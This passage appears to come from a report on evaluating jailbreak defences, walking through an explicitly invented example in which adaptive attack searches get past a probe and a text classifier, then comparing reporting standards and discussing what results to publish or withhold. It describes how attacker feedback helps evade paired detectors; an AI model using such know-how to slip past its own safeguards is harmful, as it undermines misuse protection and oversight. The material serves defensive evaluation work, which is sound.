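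The developer set the thresholds so that the probe alone, the text classifier alone and the pair each flag 0.1% of the same set of ordinary conversations. The pair also refuses 2.2% of benign requests from chemists and biologists. The adaptive search used 22,400 queries and 60 expert hours. When the system blocked an attempt, the testers let the model finish its answer privately so that the judge could grade it.

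| Invented results | One fixed attack per goal | 250 fixed attacks per goal | Adaptive search, up to 250 queries per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals broken, unguarded model | 38 | 90 | 96 |
| Goals broken, probe alone | 3 | 21 | 58 |
| Goals broken, text classifier alone | 2 | 13 | 34 |
| Goals broken, both detectors | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| 95% interval for both detectors | 0% to 4% | 1% to 10% | 10% to 26% |
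| Harmful, useful answers in the test of both, blocked or not | 38 | 2,100 | 900 |
| Of these, missed by the probe | 4 | 105 | 150 |
| Of these, missed by the text classifier | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, missed by both | 0 | 6 | 17 |

A developer who ran only the single fixed attack would report no successes. Allowing 250 fixed attacks per goal raises the total to 4, and letting the attacker learn from each result raises it to 17, so most of the gap comes from feedback. Against the unguarded model, feedback adds only 6 goals, so the main advantage of adaptive search is in avoiding the detectors rather than in getting harmful answers in general.

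Adding the probe to the text classifier halves the number of goals the adaptive search breaks, from 34 to 17, at the same false-positive rate on ordinary conversations. The single fixed attack could not have shown this improvement, because a difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance.

In the adaptive search, the probe missed 150 of the 900 useful answers and the text classifier missed 60. If those misses were independent, about 10 answers would have got past both detectors, but 17 did. A search for attacks that both detectors miss should produce some excess. Each detector also misses slightly more in the pair than it would alone, because the developer had to raise both thresholds to keep the pair's false alarms at 0.1%.

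The report should also describe a weaker search that the testers tried. It succeeded on five goals, all among the 17 on which the stronger search succeeded. If the testers had used only the weaker search, the probe and classifier together would have looked more than three times as strong.

Finally, suppose the testers rerun each of the 17 successful attacks on all 100 goals, and the best one works on 11. By FAR.AI's 75% threshold, this system has no universal jailbreak. The developer could truthfully announce either that result or that attackers succeeded on 17% of the goals, but the two statements would probably give readers very different impressions, so the report should include both.

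### How this compares with proposed standards

Several groups have proposed standards that cover part of this list. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, makes seven recommendations, including shared benchmarks with results for each category of biological risk and false-positive rates on benign prompts. It also calls for standard reporting of how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have, which corresponds to grading usefulness as well as evasion.

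GovAI's proposal goes beyond the list above. Developers would report on each major way of deploying a model, because its safeguards may differ between platforms. For example, FAR.AI tested models through their programming interfaces, so its results may not apply to a coding app or a service for approved biologists. Developers would also explain how safeguards will strengthen as models become more capable, how they reassess those safeguards after new findings, and how vetted researchers can get access with fewer restrictions.

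The proposal is less specific about the parts of a safeguard, and its summary of recommendations does not mention separate results for each detector or counts of joint misses. It also outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine many kinds of evidence into one rating. A single rating is easier for a buyer or regulator to use, but a system with two good detectors could earn the same rating as a system with one good detector and one that added nothing. The second system would be more vulnerable if an attacker learned to beat its good detector.

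The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, published in 2025, are more about the developer's overall argument. The developer states what its safeguards have to achieve, describes them, collects evidence, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why this is sufficient. A report like the one above would supply some of the evidence, but whether breaking 17 of 100 goals is acceptable depends on the requirement the developer set at the start.

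McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to develop STREAM, a related standard for reporting evaluations in the documents that accompany new models. It begins with benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, so it covers what a model could do rather than how well its safeguards hold. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks that accounts for what the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. Rating each joint bypass this way would show whether the 17 broken goals were minor or serious.

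### What to publish and what to withhold

A complete report would help attackers. Working prompts are the most obvious danger, but attackers could also use exact thresholds to tune an attack and the results for each goal to find which dangerous questions are least protected. Even a ranking of models would help them choose which one to attack first. FAR.AI still published its ranking, hoping that public comparison would push the lower-ranked developers to improve.

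Timm and colleagues removed operational details from the public version. Before release, they gave the companies an unredacted copy to correct errors and help them fix the weaknesses. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can also request one, but must explain how they intend to use it.

Nasr and colleagues were more open and published examples of successful attacks. They argue that staying silent would be more dangerous, because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. Publishing examples is reasonable for research defences tested on mostly artificial tasks, but it is much harder to justify for a universal jailbreak that gets weapons instructions from a model in public use.

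Developers can publish most of the reporting list with little risk, because success counts, budgets, intervals, joint misses and benign refusals don't reveal how an attack works. They have better reasons to withhold the prompts, the harmful answers, the exact thresholds and the results for the most sensitive goals. If they do, however, outsiders can't check that the published counts are correct.

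One solution is a confidential review by a third party. The reviewer would receive the withheld material, rerun a sample of successes and failures on the stated versions of the system, and regrade the answers. It would also read the full logs to check that the report included the failed searches. The public report would name the reviewer, describe what it checked and include any disagreements.

The review's value depends on the reviewer's independence, because a developer that chooses and pays the reviewer could pick a lenient one or limit the review to tests that went well. Agreeing on the scope before the tests begin and letting the reviewer publish its conclusions without the developer's approval would reduce both problems. Each additional copy of the attacks increases the risk of a leak, so the developer might prefer to have the reviewer work on the developer's secure computers.

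Independent testers need this kind of checking too. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they do not end up in models' training data. This keeps the scores meaningful for longer, but readers have to trust the company's account of its own test.

A reviewer that keeps secure access to the attacks after the original report could replay them whenever the developer replaces the probe or the text classifier, and publish how many attacks both detectors miss. A rise in that number would be a clear warning, but a fall would be weaker evidence of improvement because the developer may have trained the new detector on those attacks.
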